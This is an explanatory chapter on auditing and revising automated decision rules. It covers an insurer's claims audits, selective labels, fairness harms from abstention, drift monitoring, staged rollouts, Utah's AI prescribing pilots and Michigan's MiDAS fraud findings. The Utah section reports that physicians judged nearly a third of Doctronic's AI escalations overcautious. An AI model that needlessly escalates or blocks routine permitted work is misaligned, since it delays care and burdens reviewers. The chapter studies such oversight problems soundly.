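Training a model to answer "undecided" is useful when evidence is often missing and annotators can reliably recognise when it is. The insurer gets claims with missing evidence every week, so it could train its model to detect them and use the separate action rule to choose between sending the claim to an adjuster and sending the customer a letter.

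## Auditing and revising an action rule

A manager who can change a threshold in a minute also needs a way to find out whether the change helped. Some of the evidence comes from records of past decisions, which are cheap to keep, but the rest comes from investigating cases the system would otherwise have closed, which takes money and staff time.

### What to record for each decision

The log kept with a separate action rule is enough to reconstruct how the system handled a case. To judge whether it handled the case correctly, an auditor also needs the reviewer's decision and the eventual outcome. For the bicycle claim, under the thresholds for 800 review slots a week, a full record might look like this:

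| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and inputs | Claim number, with the form, receipt photo and claims history as they stood that day |
| Model version and score | Version 1, 0.30 |
| Rule version, thresholds and matching row | Rule 7, thresholds 0.20 and 0.933, row 6 |
| Action | Review |
| Reviewer | Adjuster 12, who saw the file without the score and decided to pay |
| Outcome and its source | Valid, confirmed by the shop |

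The record should include a copy of the inputs because they change. If the customer makes two more claims next year, rerunning the model on the updated history will give a different score. In the document software Filcik describes, each extracted value also links to its source page, so an auditor can check whether the software misread 200 as 2,000.

The outcome field must allow "unknown". Some systems count a refusal as correct if nobody appeals it, which makes their error rates look low regardless of how many refusals were wrong.

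### Outcomes that nobody sees

An accurate audit would record the outcome of most automated decisions as "unknown". Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their main example. The court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them, so the data lack this outcome for jailed defendants. Judges may also have seen things in court that the records omit, which makes the released defendants a poor guide to the jailed ones.

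Differences between decision-makers offer a partial solution when outcomes are known only for approved cases. Suppose a lender assigns applications at random to two loan officers. One approves 90 of every 100 and the other approves 80. The lender can have a model reject the 10 riskiest of the lenient officer's 90 approvals, then compare defaults among the remaining 80 with defaults among the strict officer's 80. The comparison is fair because both groups come from similar applicants and are the same size. But this method can't evaluate a model that would approve more applicants than the most lenient officer did.

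An automated rule makes even this comparison impossible, because it treats all claims with the same score and conditions alike. The insurer is also worse off than the lender, because a lender eventually finds out which of its loans went bad, while the insurer often never finds out whether it was right to pay or refuse a claim.

### A random audit

Auditors can estimate how common errors are by investigating a random sample of automated cases. Staff who instead pick files that look odd may find more errors per hour, but they can't estimate the overall error rate from those files alone.

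With 800 review slots, the insurer's rule automatically pays 8,700 claims a week and refuses 500. A 2 percent sample contains 174 payments and 10 refusals. If the auditors find no errors, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 1.7 percent for payments and 26 percent for refusals. Even with that audit result, up to about 130 customers a week could be having valid claims refused.

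If auditors find no bad claims in a sample of 174 payments, the insurer should worry, because this suggests that they are missing them. If the scores are calibrated and those below 0.06 average 0.03, about 330 of the 8,700 payments go to bad claims, so the sample should contain six or seven. Finding no errors in a sample of 10 refusals means very little. On similar assumptions, about 8 of the 500 refusals are wrong, and a sample of 10 would include none of them 85 percent of the time. Even if a tenth of all refusals were wrong, the sample would include none of them 35 percent of the time.

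Refusals therefore need a much higher sampling rate. Auditing 20 percent of them gives 100 audited refusals a week. If auditors find 7 errors in the 400 refusals sampled over four weeks, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3.3 percent.

Once the rates differ, the insurer has to weight each audited case by the inverse of its chance of selection:

$$\widehat{E}=\sum_{i\in S}\frac{e_i}{\pi_i},$$

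where S is the sample, e_i is 1 if decision i was wrong and 0 otherwise, and π_i is the chance that the audit would select that case. Suppose the auditors find 7 bad claims among the 174 payments and 2 valid ones among the 100 refusals. Each audited payment stands for 50 payments and each audited refusal for 5 refusals, so the estimates are 350 bad payments and 10 wrong refusals a week. Without the weights, wrong refusals would appear to be 2 in 9 of all errors, when the weighted estimate is 1 in 36. The record of every automated claim must therefore include its chance of selection, even if the audit didn't select it.

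The estimate of 350 is rough. Seven errors in 174 cases are compatible with anything from about 140 to 700 bad payments a week.

The right sampling rates depend on what the insurer wants to know. To estimate the total money lost most precisely from a given number of audits, it should sample payments and refusals at rates proportional to how much the loss varies within each, which means auditing refusals at only about twice the rate of payments. It needs the tenfold rate to draw reliable conclusions about refusals alone, which is what a refused customer would care about.

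When reviewers are scarce, an audit that takes one of the 800 review slots costs at least 100, the effective price of a review. Auditing a refusal before the letter goes out recovers about a quarter of that cost, since it prevents a loss of 1,500 in about 1.7 percent of cases. The auditor should not see the model's recommendation. The record must keep the original decision even if the audit reverses it, because otherwise the corrected cases will make the rule look more accurate than it is.

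### Groups that abstention can harm

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) examined abstention on five collections of images and text. On all five, letting the model abstain raised average accuracy but could widen the gaps between groups, and for some groups accuracy fell. In one collection, the model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background usually matched the bird. Models trained on such data tend to rely on the background, so they do badly on waterbirds photographed on land.

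An invented example with 10,000 claims shows how this happens. The model does well on 9,000 claims from long-standing customers and badly on 1,000 from recent arrivals, whose documents look different:

| | Long-standing | Recent arrivals | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, if the model decides every claim | 8,550 of 9,000 (95%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 90% |
| Right, if it decides only confident cases | 7,950 of 8,000 (99.4%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 95.3% |

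Abstention helps long-standing customers because most of the model's mistakes on their claims have low confidence. On new customers' claims, wrong answers have higher confidence than right ones, so a confidence threshold removes more right answers than wrong ones. Overall accuracy still rises by five points, and an insurer that watched only that figure would consider the threshold a success.

Jones and colleagues explain the effect with the margin, which is the model's confidence, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. They assume that a group's margins are distributed symmetrically around their average and that the distribution meets a regularity condition, and prove that more abstention then raises accuracy for a group the model gets right more than half the time and lowers it for a group the model gets right less than half the time. As a remedy, they tested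 training models to have similar accuracy in every group before any abstention. With these models, abstention improved accuracy for each group.

In *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, Shah, Bu and colleagues (2022) found the same harm when models predict quantities instead of categories. Other papers propose further remedies. *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2021) trains the model so that a given score means the same thing in every group. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) uses unlabelled cases to adjust an existing model's decisions, to avoid large differences between groups in the rate of favourable decisions. An insurer could equalise refusal rates this way and still refuse far more valid claims in one group than in another.

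These remedies need data on group membership, which an insurer may not hold, and deliberately treating groups differently may itself be illegal discrimination. The audit is the safer place to start, but it is slow for small groups. If a group accounts for 25 of the 500 weekly refusals, a 20 percent sample includes about 5 of them a week. Even with no errors, the insurer would need 12 weeks to show that the group's error rate is below 5 percent. Auditing all 25 each week would shorten this to about two and a half weeks.

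The insurer should also compare how often each group's claims go to review and how long they wait there. In the table, the model abstains on half of recent arrivals' claims and a ninth of everyone else's, so a backlog would mostly delay claims from people the model already serves badly.

### What to watch between audits

Other measures cost almost nothing because the log already contains them. None is a substitute for the audit:

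| Measure | What a change may mean | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Score distribution | Different claims, a broken input or a new model version | Whether the new scores are right |
| Share automated | Scores have crossed a threshold, or somebody edited the rule | Whether the extra automatic decisions are correct |
| Override rate, the share of the model's recommendations that reviewers overturn | A better or worse model, or more or less attentive reviewers | Anything about claims no reviewer saw |
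| Audit error | The rule makes more or fewer mistakes | The cause |
| Waiting time | More claims, fewer reviewers or harder cases | How long unfinished cases will take |
| Appeals | More wrongful refusals, or an easier appeal form | Wrong payments, or wrong refusals that customers accepted |

A fall in the override rate is the easiest of these to misread, because it can reflect either progress or adjusters who have stopped reading the files. Planted test cases can distinguish between the two. A test at hiring isn't enough, because people's performance can change later. Mou and colleagues found nine annotators who had passed an image dataset's attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session.

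The measures also differ in how quickly they reveal a change. If claims arrive independently, the share automated varies by only about 0.3 percentage points from week to week by chance, so a 2-point jump is visible immediately. Errors are rarer, so a trend in them takes longer to detect. In a weekly audit of 100 refusals, the insurer expects 1.7 errors. If it raised an alarm at 4 or more, it would have a false alarm about once every 11 weeks and still miss a doubled error rate in more than half the weeks.

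A running total works better. Each week the insurer adds the number of errors and subtracts an allowance set between the normal rate and the rate it wants to catch, here 2.5. It never lets the total go below zero:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-2.5).$$

At the normal error rate, the total keeps falling back towards zero. If the error rate doubles to 3.4 a week, the total climbs by about 0.9 a week on average, so an alarm set at 5 would usually go off within a couple of months. A lower alarm level would catch the change sooner but raise more false alarms.

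Some drift doesn't change the measures that are easy to collect, so only the audit can detect it. If a fraud ring learns what kind of receipt the model accepts, its claims will score 0.03, just like honest ones. The score distribution, the share of claims automated and the waiting time all stay the same, and nobody appeals because the claims are paid.

### Revising the rule step by step

Suppose the insurer notices that its rule applies the same score threshold to small and large claims. A wrong payment on a claim for about 200 loses 200 instead of 500. A review has an effective price of 100 while capacity is full, so the insurer should pay such a claim automatically at any score below 100/200, or 0.50. The current rule pays automatically only up to 0.20, so adjusters review about 100 small claims a week with scores between 0.20 and 0.50 that the proposed rule would pay.

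The insurer can first replay the proposed rule on logged cases. Over the past ten weeks, the change would have affected 1,000 claims, of which adjusters found 350 bad. Paying all 1,000 would have lost 70,000. Reviewing them cost 30,000 in fees and used review slots that could have saved about 70,000 on other claims. The change therefore looks worth about 3,000 a week.

This replay works because the old rule sent all the affected claims to people, whose decisions are in the log. A change in the other direction is much harder to test. If the insurer wanted to start reviewing claims with scores from 0.13 to 0.20, the log would have almost no outcomes for them, because the old rule automatically paid about 350 a week and a 2 percent audit examined about seven.

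After the replay, the insurer can keep following the old rule while logging what the new one would do with each live claim. If the new rule would handle 180 claims a week differently instead of the expected 100, something is wrong. Perhaps a form leaves the amount blank, the software reads the blank as 0, and the new rule treats the claim as small. This silent test is good at catching such faults, but the insurer can't use it to learn how customers or adjusters will react to the new rule.

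Reactions to the new rule appear only once it is in real use, so the insurer should limit the release at first. It could apply the new rule to a random half of the eligible claims and keep the old one for the rest, then investigate the paid claims as thoroughly as the reviewed ones. With about 50 claims a week in each group, the insurer would need about eight weeks to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the share of bad claims from 35 to 45 percent.

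People who learn that small claims go through easily may start to file false ones. If the insurer randomises individual claims, the experiment won't reveal this increase, because the false claims will fall in both groups. Releasing the rule in only some regions and comparing them with the rest would reveal it.

The insurer should write down when it will go back to the old rule before releasing the new one, while nobody has a result to defend. Paying small claims stops being worthwhile if more than half of them are bad, so the insurer might go back if the audited share exceeds 45 percent. It might also go back if the number of small claims rises by a quarter in the regions with the new rule. Restoring the old file takes seconds but doesn't undo decisions made under the new rule. To reopen those decisions, the insurer has to find them by searching the log for the new rule's version number.

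Finally, someone with authority approves the change and signs a record, which should include the evidence, the expected effect, the rollback conditions and a date for the next review of the rule. The date matters because the effective price of 100 for reviewing a claim comes from a shortage of adjusters. If the insurer hires enough adjusters, the price drops to 30, and paying small claims that score above 0.15 no longer makes sense.

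### Utah's pilots of AI prescribing

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that reduces physician oversight in stages. Nolla Health's AI prescribes topical acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI chooses from preapproved treatments using photographs of the face and structured clinical data, and it doesn't handle severe acne. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews the prescriptions daily. After that, a physician reviews only a weekly sample.

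Accounts of the middle stage differ slightly. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that it covers 500 patients, while Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that it ends with the 500th patient and so covers 400 patients.

If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 patients, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is 3.0 percent. If the next 400 patients also have no errors, the bound for that stage is 0.7 percent. Error-free results are unlikely, though, because the company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations, so disagreement could be nearly 4 percent. Four disagreements in 100 patients would give an upper bound of 8.9 percent, and 16 in 400 would give 6.0 percent.

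Most disagreements about acne cream are harmless, so the rate of serious harm, such as a severe reaction that the AI should have foreseen, matters more. Even with no such case in all 500 patients, the rate could be as high as 6 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 patients without a case. The weekly samples could eventually add up to that many, but if a physician checked 20 prescriptions in one week and found nothing wrong, that sample would rule out only error rates above 14 percent.

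The early stages would almost certainly expose a system that fails on a fifth of its patients, and a topical treatment limits the damage from rarer mistakes. But these stages are much too small to show that the AI is as safe as a dermatologist.

A pilot needs a limit on errors as well as a number of patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set such limits for another pilot, in which the company Legion uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions. Physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests, which they review before renewal, and on more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. After that, a random sample is reviewed each month. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3 percent would have about a 13 percent chance of passing the first stage. Even after a system passes the second, its true rate could plausibly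 be as high as about 1.6 percent.

Agreement is an imperfect measure of safety, as Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic illustrates. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for common medicines, with a physician checking every case in the first phase. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives five months of data. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI escalated the remaining 28 percent of cases, and physicians considered 31 percent of those escalations overcautious.

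Agreement of 91 percent would fall below both of Legion's pass marks. But according to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, clinicians in early data agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as with each other. If two doctors agree on only about nine renewals in ten, a competent doctor could fail a test with a pass mark of 98 percent. A better test would measure how often doctors disagree on the same cases and grade each disagreement by its risk. The state has risk grades for the disagreements reported in its status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. They ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", though Doctronic supplied the analyses. The state later added outside validation of the company's data and removed one drug from the list.

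Selective labels will complicate the later phases. A physician now sees every request, so the state learns about both kinds of mistake. Out of 100 requests, six or seven are renewals on which the physician wanted more information, and about nine are needless escalations. Once the AI renews prescriptions alone, physicians will still see every escalation but only some of the renewals, so the state will learn about all the needless escalations but only a sample of the mistaken renewals. An operator who compares the two without correcting for the unseen renewals will keep finding reasons to loosen the rule.

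Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes after adoption with less scrutiny than the original product received. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the 12-month contract for the Nolla pilot, addresses this by requiring written approval, signed by all parties, for any amendment to the company's proposal, which includes the safety protocol. The clause protects patients only from changes to what the protocol specifies, so the protocol should name the model version as well as the drugs.

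### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to decide whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. When a claimant's records didn't match an employer's, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described claimants' allegations that the questionnaires often went to online accounts people no longer used, and that the system treated a failure to answer within ten days as fraud. The penalty could be four times the benefits received.

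The state's unemployment agency later re-examined the cases and published the results in 2017. Of 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, 85 percent were wrong. Of 22,589 findings with some human involvement, 44 percent were wrong. The difference doesn't measure the value of human review, since staff may have handled different kinds of cases, but a 44 percent error rate gives little reason to trust the agency's review process.

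A small audit would have been enough here, because ten automated findings drawn at random in the first month would have contained eight or nine mistakes. The low number of appeals was poor evidence of accuracy because people who never saw the questionnaire often didn't know that the state had accused them. Some found out only when it seized their tax refunds. In 2022 the state agreed to pay 20 million dollars to settle a lawsuit by people it had wrongly accused.

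### American guidance on model risk

In 2011, the Federal Reserve advised US banks on how to check their models in a letter known as SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance recommends validating a model before its first use, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring it as products, customers and markets change. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing to get the model changed. The same principles apply to models a bank buys from a vendor.

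The guidance is not enforceable. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The OCC, which regulates national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

A lender can compare its model's predictions with real outcomes only for the loans it made, a problem known as selective labels. To learn about the applicants it turned down, it would have to approve some of them at random and accept the losses.

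The scope of the guidance is also awkward for an organisation that keeps its action rule separate from its model. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory, and it excludes deterministic rule-based processes without such theory. The bank's scoring model clearly counts. A file containing two thresholds might not, at least if somebody chose them by intuition. Thresholds calculated from costs and calibrated probabilities have a stronger case for inclusion, so a bank that reads the definition narrowly could scrutinise well-founded thresholds while ignoring guessed ones. The guidance does recognise that an accurate model can be risky if a bank misuses it, which is a good reason to validate the thresholds together with the score.

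The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, although it says banks should still have appropriate controls for them. A bank that replaced its scoring model with a language model would move the decision outside the guidance without making it safer. The regulators have said they plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of generative AI and AI agents.
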